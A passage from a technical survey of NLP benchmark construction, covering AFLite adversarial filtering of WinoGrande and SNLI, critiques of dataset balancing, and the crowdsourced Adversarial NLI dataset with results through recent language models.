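In the first round, each classifier leaves about 79% of the questions out of its training set, so each question gets about 50 predictions from the 64 classifiers. If 45 of them are right, the question scores 45/50 = 0.90 and is removed if it ranks among the top 500. A question with 35 correct predictions scores 0.70 and stays, but its score may change in later rounds because those classifiers train on different questions.

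AFLite removes 500 questions per round, so it takes about 70 rounds to cut 47,000 questions to the final 12,282. Near the end, each classifier trains on most of the remaining questions, so each question gets only about a dozen predictions and the scores are much coarser than in the first rounds.

Users of the method choose these settings to suit their data and computing budget. For SNLI, Le Bras and colleagues trained each classifier on 50,000 examples and removed up to 10,000 examples per round. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023), a study of how models judge the order of events, used 20 classifiers and a threshold of 0.8.

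### The ideal that AFLite approximates

Le Bras and colleagues describe AFLite as a practical approximation of an ideal procedure they call AFOPT. Let Φ be the embeddings, M a family of classifiers such as linear classifiers, and S a subset of the dataset. The representation bias R(Φ, S, M) is the expected accuracy of a classifier from M trained on part of S and tested on the rest. AFOPT finds the subset with the lowest R among all subsets of at least n examples.

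Nobody can compute this for a dataset of realistic size. Even for one subset, the exact R is an average over every way of splitting it into training and held-out parts, and the number of splits grows exponentially with the subset's size. Le Bras and colleagues avoid this by rearranging the sum. If all held-out parts have the same size, R equals the average, over the examples in S, of the probability that a classifier trained without an example classifies it correctly. Each example then contributes separately to the bias, and AFLite can estimate that contribution from 64 random splits.

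The number of possible subsets is also exponential, so AFLite removes the most predictable examples first. Suppose a subset had three examples with predictabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Its R would be 0.6, and removing the first example would lower it to 0.45 if the other two values stayed the same. They may not, because the classifiers now have different training data. AFLite recomputes the scores in the next round, but it never looks ahead before a removal or puts an example back, so it isn't guaranteed to find the best subset or one close to it.

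The theory defines exactly what the filter minimises, which is how well simple classifiers can do with a given set of features, but it doesn't define a shortcut. If RoBERTa's embeddings make some true regularity of language easy for a linear classifier to detect, even the ideal procedure would remove the examples that show it.

Le Bras and colleagues tested AFLite on artificial data. They arranged points in concentric circles, with the circle determining the class, so that no linear classifier could separate the classes by position. They then gave 75% of the points extra features that revealed the class. With the circles furthest apart, filtering cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, about chance, while a classifier that could learn the circles fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. With the circles closest together, the second classifier fell further, from 83.8% to 70.7%. AFLite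 removed the shortcut in both cases but somewhat hurt performance on the real task. These conditions suited AFLite because the shortcut was linear and the task was not, and there is no reason to expect language data to divide so neatly.

### What was left of WinoGrande

Many of the questions that AFLite removed followed a sentiment pattern. In one pair, a monkey loves playing with balls and ignores some blocks because he finds them "exciting" or "dull." "Exciting" refers to the balls he likes and "dull" to the blocks he ignores, so matching words by sentiment answers both questions. Word counts would not reveal this pattern, because it depends on how parts of the sentence relate to each other. In one pair that AFLite kept, Robert wakes at nine and Samuel at six, and one of them has less (or more) time to get ready for school.

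Sakaguchi and colleagues measured the effect of filtering by comparing the distributions of the embeddings for the two possible answers, along the direction in which the embeddings varied most. The KL divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical, was 2.53 before filtering, 2.51 after random removal of questions, 2.42 after a filter based on word associations, and 0.12 after AFLite. This confirms that AFLite worked as intended, but only as measured on the same embeddings it used for filtering.

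The 12,282 remaining questions became a training set of 9,248, a development set of 1,267 and a test set of 1,767. The researchers also released the removed questions as extra training data, for a full training set of 40,938. The models in this table were tested on the filtered questions:

| | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| People (majority of three) | 94.0% |
| RoBERTa, full training set | 79.1% |
| BERT, full training set | 64.9% |
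| RoBERTa, trained on an older set of similar questions | 58.9% |
| RoBERTa, seeing only the words near the blank | 50.0% |
| Guessing | 50% |

People still found the questions easy, and BERT, which wasn't used in the filtering, did worse than RoBERTa, which supplied the embeddings. This is good evidence that the test was harder. But AFLite could remove one twin and keep the other, which then lost the protection against word association that the pairs were designed to give. About a third of the questions lack a twin according to Sakaguchi and colleagues, and slightly more than half according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). That paper also argues that many of the filtered sentences don't meet the original criteria for a Winograd schema. By 2022, UNICORN, the fine-tuned T5 model that had also led on HellaSwag, had reached 91.2% on WinoGrande.

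### Training on WinoGrande

Sakaguchi and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa on WinoGrande and evaluated it on related tests. They compared its results with those of models trained on DPR, an older set of 1,886 similar questions, or only on the target test's own training data.

| Test | Comparison model's training | Comparison model | With WinoGrande | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSC | DPR | 83.1% | 90.1% | 96.5% |
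| PDP (pronouns) | DPR | 86.3% | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| KnowRef (pronouns in web text) | DPR | 84.2% | 85.6% | 92.0% |
| DPR | DPR | 91.7% | 93.1% | 95.2% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | COPA | 86.4% | 90.6% | 99.0% |

Some of these gains are tiny. The gain on PDP is one question out of 80. The gain on COPA is more interesting because it is about 21 more correct answers out of 500, on a task that has nothing to do with pronouns.

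None of this can be credited to the filtering, because the model trained on the full set, including the more than three-quarters of questions that AFLite had removed. The obvious explanation is the amount of data, since the full set is over twenty times the size of DPR. There was no matched-size comparison to test other explanations.

The WinoGrande paper's closest comparison of filtered and unfiltered training data appears in a footnote, and it counts against filtering. BERT and RoBERTa both scored at chance on WinoGrande's test when trained on only the 9,248 filtered questions. RoBERTa scored 74.7% when trained on a random quarter of the full training set, 10,234 questions. AFLite had evidently removed most of what a model could learn from that many examples, and some of it must have been useful for the questions that remained. Sakaguchi and colleagues also advised taking the gains on older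 tests from training on WinoGrande "with a grain of salt," since those tests might share shortcuts with WinoGrande.

### Filtering SNLI and other datasets

Le Bras and colleagues ran AFLite on SNLI using embeddings from a RoBERTa model trained on a tenth of the data. They kept 92,000 of about 550,000 training examples and filtered the test items the same way. As a control, they trained models on 92,000 randomly chosen examples. The first two columns give accuracy on ordinary SNLI items, and the last on filtered ones.

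| | All training data | Random 92,000 | Filtered 92,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 57.0% |
| ESIM+ELMo | 88.7% | 86.0% | 51.9% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

Having less data explains only about four of the 30 points RoBERTa lost. The control doesn't show how much of the rest comes from harder test items and how much from poorer training data, because both change in the last column. The hypothesis-only score fell by more than 23 points, so the filter removed much of the known artifact without anyone having to describe it.

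The repeated rounds also matter, because RoBERTa still scored 72.1% when the researchers removed the most predictable examples in one pass with one model. It scored 78.9% when they filtered with a much weaker adversary model, ESIM with older word embeddings. AFLite lowered RoBERTa's score from 90.3% to 66.2% on MNLI and from 93.7% to 77.7% on QNLI, where the task is to say whether a sentence answers a question. The method also works on images, lowering the best classifier's score on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from 84.4% to 63.5%. Training on a random sample of equal size gave 78.8%.

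Filtering SNLI with AFLite lowered human accuracy by 10 points, even though people went from 4.5 points behind RoBERTa to 15 points ahead of it. Some of the published examples suggest why human accuracy fell. AFLite removed an item that pairs a caption about a smiling man in a green apron with the hypothesis "A man smiles," which is easy because it is plainly true. It kept an item in which an older gentleman speaks at a podium and the hypothesis is "A man giving a speech." The official label is neutral, but many readers would call it an entailment.

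### Do models trained on filtered data generalise better?

For this question, Le Bras and colleagues used a milder filter that kept 182,000 SNLI examples, and compared three RoBERTa models on out-of-domain tests. One test, HANS, consists of sentence pairs that share most of their words. A model that treats overlap as a sign of entailment will wrongly conclude that "The judge saw the doctor" entails "The doctor saw the judge." The researchers scored only the HANS pairs where the hypothesis does not follow. The Diagnostics are hand-written items grouped by the ability they require, and the Stress tests target known weaknesses such as misspellings. All scores are averages over five training runs.

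| Test | All 550,000 | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, same words rearranged | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| HANS, hypothesis is a run of words from the premise | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| HANS, hypothesis is a complete phrase from the premise | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| Diagnostics, world knowledge | 51.8% | 56.4% | 53.9% |
| Stress, competence | 77.9% | 68.4% | 79.1% |
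| Stress, noise | 79.8% | 78.6% | 79.5% |

The HANS results are the best evidence for using AFLite to make training data. The filtered and random training sets are the same size, the shortcut is known, and the filtered data gains 25 to 38 points over the random data. The filtered third of SNLI even beat the whole dataset. On the other tests in the table, filtered data did about as well as all the data, and the random sample was ahead on world knowledge.

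Two things weaken the HANS result somewhat. The scores vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points for the filtered model in the third row. The filtered data also contain many more neutral examples than contradictions, so a model trained on them might just answer "neutral" more often, which counts as correct on every HANS pair in the table. Scores on the pairs where the hypothesis does follow would help distinguish better inference from a greater tendency to answer "neutral."

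Le Bras and colleagues also fine-tuned SNLI-trained models on each of the three rounds of Adversarial NLI. On the first round, the model initially trained on filtered SNLI scored 65.1%, compared with 58.5% for the model initially trained on all of SNLI. The gains on the other two rounds were 0.8 and 2.7 points. These were single runs, but the filtered set was smaller, so extra data can't explain the gains. For images, training on all the data worked better than filtering. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, the best model scored 10.4% after training on filtered data, 8.5% after training on a random subset of the same size and 20.6% after training on the full dataset.

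### Whether a filtered test ranks models fairly

Phang and colleagues examined how much AFLite's results depend on the choice of adversary model. They filtered only the test items of SNLI, MNLI, Cosmos QA and Social IQA, and left the evaluated models' training data unchanged. This separates the two effects that the SNLI experiment had mixed. In each round, they trained the linear classifiers on training examples, used them to score the test items, and removed every test item that scored above the threshold. With most adversaries, the first round removed more than half of the items.

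Filtering made the tests harder. Most of the 18 models scored between 80% and 90% on ordinary MNLI items, but none scored above 45% on the items that remained after filtering with the strongest adversary. The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary, most of all on the two NLI datasets. When the adversary and the evaluated model came from the same pretrained model, the evaluated model typically fell several places, so a developer would have an advantage if a rival supplied the adversary. No model rose in rank on a test filtered with itself, and the only ones that didn't fall were among the weakest and had no room to fall.

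Phang and colleagues offer a more charitable explanation for the unstable rankings. If the filter removes everything that models can solve, they mostly guess on the remaining examples, which makes their rankings random. On the hardest version of MNLI, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45%, so a few examples could move a model several places. Results on Cosmos QA and Social IQA partly support this explanation. Most models scored far above chance on these datasets, and the stronger ones tended to stay ahead, although the exact order still depended on the adversary. Random guessing does not explain why models related to the adversary were consistently penalized.

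The second problem is that the five people who labelled each test item in SNLI and MNLI agreed less about the items that survived filtering when the adversary was stronger. Items removed in the first round had high agreement whatever the adversary. Low agreement can mean that an item is difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and accuracy against a majority label does not distinguish between these cases. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for such items and asking models to predict the distribution of people's answers. They also suggest filtering with several different adversaries, which could spread the penalty across models but would not help with disputed labels, because every adversary selected for them.

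WinoGrande is better protected against disputed labels than SNLI because its workers checked for ambiguity before filtering. But the filtering used a single adversary, RoBERTa, which was also the best model in the original results. RoBERTa's 79.1% may therefore be lower than an equally capable model from another family would have scored.

### Should shortcuts come out of the training data at all?

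Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that no amount of filtering can produce training data free of shortcuts. They describe an arms race in which dataset builders filter harder and developers train larger models, which find subtler patterns. Accuracy on WinoGrande rose from 79% to 90% within a couple of years, and it rose similarly on several other filtered datasets.

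They first argue that removing too little leaves shortcuts behind. Their example is a toy sentiment dataset in which "very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the four pairs, and it will then misjudge "not very good" because it has learned that "very good" is positive.

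Removing too much makes the task impossible to learn. Suppose the output is 1 when two binary digits differ and 0 when they match. Neither digit alone predicts the output, but the pair determines it. To stop pairs from predicting the output, a dataset builder has to include every pair with both outputs, and then there is nothing left to learn. The same holds for texts of any length if the builder balances every combination of words. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that there is a safe middle ground between removing too little and too much, or that an algorithm could find it.

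Schwartz and Stanovsky add that a perfect balance would be undesirable even if someone achieved it. Readers constantly rely on default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift or that an elephant is taller than a zebra. These assumptions fail in some contexts, but a model without them would understand very little. Schwartz and Stanovsky would prefer training data with more negation, sarcasm and metaphor, so that models learn when a default fails. They also want models that can decline to answer. They gave a RoBERTa sentiment classifier a sentence whose writer was greatly surprised that a film was different from expected. The classifier labeled it "positive" with 99.99% confidence, though nobody could tell from the sentence whether the surprise was pleasant.

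The argument is sound about the extremes, and the chance-level result from WinoGrande's filtered training set looks like a case of removing too much. But the argument does not rule out a useful level of filtering between the extremes. There was one in the circles experiment, and the HANS results suggest that the milder filter on SNLI was another. Schwartz and Stanovsky agree that filtering can remove some shortcuts and improve generalisation. They object to relying on ever harsher filters as the main remedy.

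Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, reverse the procedure by putting the easy examples in the training set and the hard ones in the test set. They argue that filtered training data still contain subtle shortcuts that nobody can track, whereas a model that trains on obvious shortcuts and succeeds on examples where these fail has shown that it does not depend on them. One of their three methods for finding hard examples sorts a dataset into ten clusters of similar embeddings and selects the examples whose label is rare in their cluster. They then trained RoBERTa-large on either the easy examples alone or a random sample of the same size, about 80% of the data in each case.

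| Dataset | Ordinary test, random training | Ordinary test, easy training | Hard test, random training | Hard test, easy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 90.3% | 88.4% | 71.9% | 50.5% |
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 91.6% | 88.3% | 71.8% | 31.3% |
| Adversarial NLI | 55.1% | 51.2% | 44.2% | 12.3% |

The ordinary-test scores for easy training are averages over all three ways of choosing examples. Trained on easy examples, the model did nearly as well on the ordinary test, but it failed badly on examples where the usual pattern did not hold. On HANS, its accuracy on pairs where the hypothesis does not follow fell from 55.7% to 2.9%. Even Adversarial NLI, which people had written to defeat models, contained such patterns.

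The results also suggest that filtering works by giving more weight to hard examples already in the data, and that it can do little when there are hardly any. When Reif and Schwartz filtered the easy MNLI training set, keeping only the third of examples on which a model's confidence varied most, accuracy on the hard test rose from 50.5% to 51.4%. A method that changes the training loss instead of the data reached 50.7%. Putting back a fifth of the hard examples closed about half the gap on the hard tests, but putting back 70% did not close it fully.

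As a test of models, this design shares some of AFLite's problems. A smaller RoBERTa selected the hard items, and an item whose label differs from those of its neighbours may just be mislabelled. The design is also partly responsible for scores far below chance, because models learn a pattern from the training set and are then tested on items that break it. Another model family, DeBERTa, lost nearly as much accuracy as RoBERTa on average, so the effect isn't limited to the family used to select the items.

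### WinoGrande in other words

Developers still report WinoGrande scores for new models, mostly on the development set, whose answers are public. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) paraphrased that set to test whether models score as well when the wording changes. They used five language models to generate paraphrases with the blank at the end of the sentence, then picked the best and corrected 433 by hand. They dropped 82 questions with grammatical errors or other faults. All ten models in the main comparison did worse on the paraphrases. Llama 2 70B fell from 78% to 70%, Gemma 2 9B from 74% to 68% and OPT 66B from 69% to 58%.

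One possible reason is that the original questions appeared in the models' pretraining data. Gevers and colleagues searched two public collections of pretraining text. The Pile contained none of the questions, yet the score of Pythia 12B, which was trained on it, still fell from 63% to 52%. RedPajama contained 22, all in academic papers that quoted them as examples. The Llama 1 models, which the researchers matched to RedPajama, did not do significantly better on those 22 than on the rest, although 22 questions are too few to rule out a moderate advantage. The researchers also labelled and rewrote 100 questions from the test set, whose answers have never been public, and scores mostly dropped on these too. Verbatim copies in pretraining data are therefore unlikely to be the main cause. The questions could still have been used in later stages of training, which nobody outside the companies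 can check.

Gevers and colleagues suspect that WinoGrande still contains shortcuts that AFLite, with its 2019 embeddings, could not detect. Their experiment can't establish this, because it changed the scoring along with the wording. For the original questions, they filled in each option and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the words after it. The paraphrases put the blank at the end, with no words after it, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the options themselves. Some paraphrases also sound less natural than the originals. The researchers plan a third version that changes the wording but leaves the blank in the middle, so that the original scoring still applies.

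## Adversarial NLI: examples written to fool a model

AFLite only selects from existing examples. For Adversarial NLI (ANLI), Nie and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write new ones that would fool a model, which responded to each attempt, over three rounds with a stronger model in each. The researchers wanted a test that would stay difficult for longer than SNLI and MNLI, on which models already scored around 90%, and training examples that would fix the weaknesses the crowdworkers exposed.

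### One round of collection

One item from the second round shows how the process works:

1. A writer received a Wikipedia passage and a target label. The passage explained that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The target was contradiction, which the instructions phrased as "definitely incorrect."
2. The writer submitted the hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The screen showed the probability the model gave to each label, and its answer was entailment. If it had answered contradiction, the writer would have tried again with the same passage and label, up to ten times in all.
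3. Because the model was wrong, the writer added a short explanation, in this case that melee weapons are good for hand-to-hand combat but not for ranged combat.
4. Two other people labelled the pair. One chose contradiction and the other neutral, so a third person broke the tie by choosing contradiction, and the writer's label stood.

The hypothesis borrows most of its words from the passage, so it would also mislead a model that relies on word overlap.

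When two checkers agreed on a different label from the writer's, they overruled the writer, and the example could only go into the training set. Pay rose as the rounds got harder, and writers earned a bonus for each confirmed model error. After each round, the researchers split the examples into training, development and test sets. They reserved some writers for the test set so that a model could not score well just by learning the habits of writers in the training set. They then trained a new model on the old and new data, and writers tried to fool that model in the next round.

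### Three rounds and three adversaries

The adversary in the first round was BERT-Large. For the other two rounds, Nie and colleagues trained several copies of RoBERTa with different random seeds and picked one at random for each attempt, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. FEVER, in the table below, is a dataset of claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
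|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | BERT-Large | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Adversary's training data | SNLI, MNLI | The same, FEVER and round 1 | The same and round 2 |
| Source of passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to articles |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Confirmed error rate | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average attempts per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

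The confirmed error rate is the share of all collected examples that the model got wrong and other people verified. The rate fell after the first round, but the drop can't be attributed to adversarial training alone, because the adversary also changed from BERT to RoBERTa and the limit on attempts rose from five to ten. The higher limit may have added more failed attempts on difficult passages. The Wikipedia passages of the second and third rounds allow a better comparison, because the type of model and the limit stayed the same. The rate on those passages fell modestly, from 8.1% to 6.9%.

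Most of the 162,865 training examples did not fool a model. The overall confirmed error rate was 9.5%, or roughly 16,000 examples. Of these, 6,400 went into the development and test sets, leaving about 10,000 for training, or 6% of the training set. Most of the rest are attempts that the adversary answered correctly, and nobody checked their labels. When Nie and colleagues trained on equal numbers of confirmed errors and unverified examples, the confirmed errors were much more useful. In the later rounds, the model trained on unverified examples performed at chance.

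People found the labels about as clear as those of ordinary datasets. Checkers agreed with the writer's label 86.1%, 84.6% and 83.9% of the time in the three rounds, compared with 85.8% for SNLI and 85.2% for MNLI. The items were also hard for models that had not been used to collect them. BERT trained on SNLI and MNLI scored 28.9% on the second round's test set, which was written to fool RoBERTa. Guessing would be expected to score 33.3%.

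The choice of adversary still affected the scores. After training on all the data, RoBERTa beat BERT by 16 points on the first round, which people had written to fool BERT. On the third round, written to fool RoBERTa, it scored 44.4%, while the best BERT model scored 46.1% and XLNet, another model, scored 48.3%. RoBERTa was the strongest of the three on MNLI, so its lower score probably reflects its role as adversary. Phang and colleagues later found the same kind of penalty in tests filtered with AFLite.

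### What the writers tried

In a follow-up paper, *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) examined what a reader has to do to label each item correctly. One linguist spent several hundred hours tagging all 3,200 development items with 40 types of inference. An item can have several tags, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Needed for the right label | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
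|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, including dates and ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic inferences, such as negation and comparison | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Working out who or what a word refers to | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Wordplay, syntax or implied meaning | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Outside facts or a sense of what is plausible | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |
| Linguist disagreed with the official label | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.2% |

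Williams and colleagues interpret the fall in numerical items as a sign that the method was working. If the first adversary was bad with numbers, many examples would involve them. The next adversary would learn from those examples, and writers would have to find other ways to fool it.

The timing doesn't fit this explanation very well. The second adversary had trained on the first round's examples, yet the share of numerical items fell by only about two points. The large drop came in the third round, when the researchers added sources other than Wikipedia, whose articles often give a date in the first line. Nie and colleagues found numbers in 72% of the development passages in the first round, 73% in the second and 42% in the third. The change of passages probably explains much of the fall, perhaps most.

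### Did ANLI produce state-of-the-art results?

The abstract of the published paper states that training on ANLI "leads to state-of-the-art performance on a variety of popular NLI benchmarks." The benchmarks are SNLI and MNLI. The previous best score on SNLI was 91.6%, and RoBERTa's developers had reported 90.2% on both parts of MNLI. The paper's main results include RoBERTa models trained with and without ANLI:

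| RoBERTa's training data | SNLI | MNLI, genres seen in training | MNLI, other genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | 92.6% | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| The same and FEVER | 92.7% | 90.6% | 90.5% |
| The same and ANLI round 1 | 92.8% | 90.9% | 90.7% |
| The same and ANLI round 2 | 92.9% | 91.0% | 90.7% |
| The same and ANLI round 3 | 92.6% | 91.0% | 90.6% |

The model in the first row beat all the earlier records without training on any ANLI examples. Adding FEVER and all of ANLI to its training data did not change its scores on SNLI or on MNLI's other genres, and raised its remaining MNLI score by 0.2 points, or about 20 items out of nearly 10,000. The records therefore came from RoBERTa and from combining SNLI with MNLI. After training on ANLI, BERT scored 0.4 points lower on SNLI and about one point lower on MNLI.

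These results do support Nie and colleagues' weaker claim that adding adversarial data does little harm on ordinary tests. Dinan and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier did worse on ordinary messages, but it was trained on adversarial messages in place of ordinary ones, while the ANLI models were still trained on all of SNLI and MNLI.

### Replacing ordinary examples with adversarial ones

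To compare training sets of equal size, Nie and colleagues replaced some SNLI and MNLI examples with the same number of ANLI examples. They did this once with a reduced training set and once at the full size of SNLI and MNLI combined, about 943,000 examples. The scores are for RoBERTa on the development sets, with one MNLI figure for genres seen in training and one for other genres.

| Training data | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 | SNLI | MNLI |
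|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced size, ordinary only | 45.1% | 26.1% | 27.1% | 92.5% | 89.8% / 89.7% |
| Reduced size, part ANLI | 72.6% | 42.9% | 42.0% | 92.3% | 90.3% / 89.6% |
| Full size, ordinary only | 48.0% | 24.8% | 31.1% | 93.2% | 90.8% / 90.6% |
| Full size, part ANLI | 73.3% | 42.4% | 40.5% | 93.3% | 90.8% / 90.7% |

The gains on ANLI range from 9 to 28 points, and the amount of data can't explain them. On SNLI and MNLI, no difference exceeds half a point, and two of the six favor the ordinary examples. The researchers concluded that adversarial examples are more data-efficient than ordinary ones. That holds for ANLI's own tests, but for ordinary tests the table shows only that replacing ordinary examples with adversarial ones didn't noticeably reduce accuracy.

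Even this comparison is hard to interpret without a third model trained only on the remaining ordinary examples. At full size, ANLI replaced about a sixth of the data. A model trained on 780,000 ordinary examples might score the same as one trained on 943,000, in which case the ANLI examples contributed nothing to the scores on ordinary tests. The comparison also changes the source of the text along with the collection method, and ANLI's passages are much longer than SNLI's captions. Separating the effects of source and method requires a randomized study like the one by Kaushik and colleagues.

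RoBERTa trained on ANLI alone scored 86.3% and 86.5% on the two parts of MNLI, about the same as BERT trained on SNLI and MNLI (86.7% and 86.4%). It had about a sixth as many training examples and none from MNLI, so a model can evidently learn a good deal about inference in general from ANLI. RoBERTa is a better model than BERT, though, and scored more than four points higher when trained on SNLI and MNLI. These figures don't show how well it would have done with as many ordinary examples (163,000) from another source.

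### Stress tests and shortcuts

Outside ANLI's own test sets, training on ANLI helped most clearly on tests of specific weaknesses. Nie and colleagues compared RoBERTa trained with and without ANLI on a set of artificial stress tests and on SNLI-Hard, the SNLI items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. They first tuned each model on each test's development set. For stress tests with two parts, the table shows results for the part based on MNLI genres seen in training.

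| Test | Without ANLI | With ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical reasoning | 62.1% | 80.6% |
| Antonyms | 81.6% | 85.9% |
| Length | 88.0% | 88.4% |
| Spelling errors | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Negation | 61.9% | 62.2% |
| Word overlap | 67.9% | 67.4% |
| SNLI, Hard items | 84.5% | 84.7% |

The gain of more than 18 points on numerical reasoning is far too large to be explained by somewhat more data. About 40% of the items in the first two rounds depended on numbers, and RoBERTa seems to have learned a skill from ANLI that SNLI and MNLI rarely required. It is unclear whether the adversary mattered. Its failures on numbers may have led writers to use them, but the Wikipedia passages were full of dates anyway, and RoBERTa might have learned much the same skill from ordinary hypotheses about the same passages.

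The researchers wrote that ANLI was also particularly useful for negation and word overlap. Their table doesn't support this, because the negation score barely changed and the word overlap score fell slightly. The improvement appears only in comparison with a much older model from the paper that introduced the stress tests.

These two tests and the Hard items measure reliance on shortcuts most directly. A model that relied less on give-away words or overlap should have improved on them, and RoBERTa did not. ANLI thus made the model better at something new without measurably reducing its dependence on these known shortcuts.

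### What a model can score without the context

Nie and colleagues also trained versions of RoBERTa that were given only the hypothesis. On the second and third rounds, these did almost as well as the model given both the premise and the hypothesis.

| RoBERTa | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, trained on all four datasets | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% |
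| Hypothesis only, trained on all four | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% | 71.4% |
| Hypothesis only, trained on ANLI | 51.0% | 42.6% | 41.5% | 47.0% |
| Hypothesis only, trained on SNLI and MNLI | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% | 71.8% |
| Guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | about 33% |

Models that read the passage scored 24 points higher than models given only the hypothesis in the first round, 2.6 points higher in the second and 1.6 in the third. The researchers considered whether the training data were bad or the tests were very hard. They ruled out bad training data because a model trained only on ANLI did well on MNLI. They concluded that the tests were so hard that the best models of the time could not outperform a model given only the hypothesis.

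That seems right, but it leaves out the hypothesis-only model's score of 43% to 50%. The three labels are balanced in the test sets, so a score well above 33% means the hypotheses contain clues. The last model's results in the table suggest where these clues come from. Clues learned from SNLI and MNLI didn't help on ANLI, as expected if writers had to avoid them to beat a model trained on those datasets. A hypothesis-only model trained on ANLI itself did much better, so the writers must have left new clues.

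Selecting examples that fool a model can itself create such clues, as Gururangan and colleagues had warned about filtering. If the adversary tends to label hypotheses containing "never" as contradictions, the word will be associated with the other two labels among the confirmed errors. World knowledge may also help a model guess the label. One third-round hypothesis is that a lamppost was stationary when a biker hit it, and a model could guess that this is true with little help from the news report.

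The writers' personal habits probably play a small part as well. Before any training on ANLI, RoBERTa scored 31.1% on the whole test set and 31.4% on items by writers whose work was kept out of the training data. After training on ANLI, it scored 53.7% and 49.7%. The four-point gap appears only after training, which suggests that the model learned something about the other writers' style, though Nie and colleagues called the difference negligible.

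We can therefore learn very little about how well RoBERTa understood the passages from a score of 44% on the third round. ANLI was a hard test for the models of 2019 and 2020, but it could barely distinguish understanding from informed guessing.

### From GPT-3 to the models of 2026

GPT-3 was the first very large language model tested on ANLI. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that all the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored almost exactly at chance, even with solved examples in the prompt. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, showed what its developers called "signs of life" on the third round, where it closed almost half the gap between chance and the best fine-tuned model.

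Developers then mostly stopped reporting NLI scores. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found no major language model release after GPT-3 that included one, and examined whether the old tests were still useful. They ran three Llama 3.1 models and three Mistral models, all without post-training, on five NLI datasets, including the 1,200 development items of ANLI's third round. All six models did poorly without examples in the prompt. A single example helped a lot, and the benefit levelled off at around ten.

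ANLI was the hardest of the five tests. The best model, with 405 billion parameters, did not exceed 70% accuracy, and larger models clearly beat smaller ones. On αNLI, a test of plausible explanations built with adversarial filtering, accuracy had already levelled off at about 85% with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Madaan and colleagues also trained two models from scratch and tested them during training. The larger one began to improve on ANLI after 250 billion tokens, and its accuracy then rose fairly steadily, so ANLI could be useful for tracking the training of models that size.

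*The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) reports more recent results from a study of how best to fill a prompt with solved examples. Its scores on the third round are macro-F1, which averages performance over the three labels. The last column gives the best result from four ranges of example length, so its scores are slightly inflated.

| Model | No examples | Best with examples |
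|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 45.5 | 50.4 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 46.5 | 51.9 |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 47.0 | 53.2 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 60.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen 3, 30B | 60.5 | 64.1 |
| Phi-4 | 61.5 | 63.9 |

In all three families, the larger model leads by at least ten points. The test is less reliable for ranking models of similar size, since the order of the three large models changes when they get examples.

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight language models in November 2026 on MNLI and all three rounds of Adversarial NLI, then repeated the tests with all the nouns removed. The last two columns show how much of each model's above-chance accuracy remained without the nouns, from 100% if it lost none to 0% if it fell to chance.

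| Model | MNLI | ANLI, average of rounds | Kept without nouns, MNLI | Kept without nouns, ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 51.4% | 68% | 14% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 55.6% | 47% | 25% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 56.1% | 72% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 57.7% | 49% | 25% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 61.6% | 70% | 19% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 63.6% | 36% | 23% |
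| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 71.4% | 56% | 26% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 75.2% | 63% | 29% |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 77.9% | 43% | 38% |

ANLI still separates these models. The two OLMo models differ by half a point on MNLI but by ten points on ANLI. The later rounds have also stayed harder, although nobody wrote them to fool such models. After a correction for its bias toward certain answers, OLMo 3 32B scored 74.0%, 61.1% and 56.8% on the three rounds.

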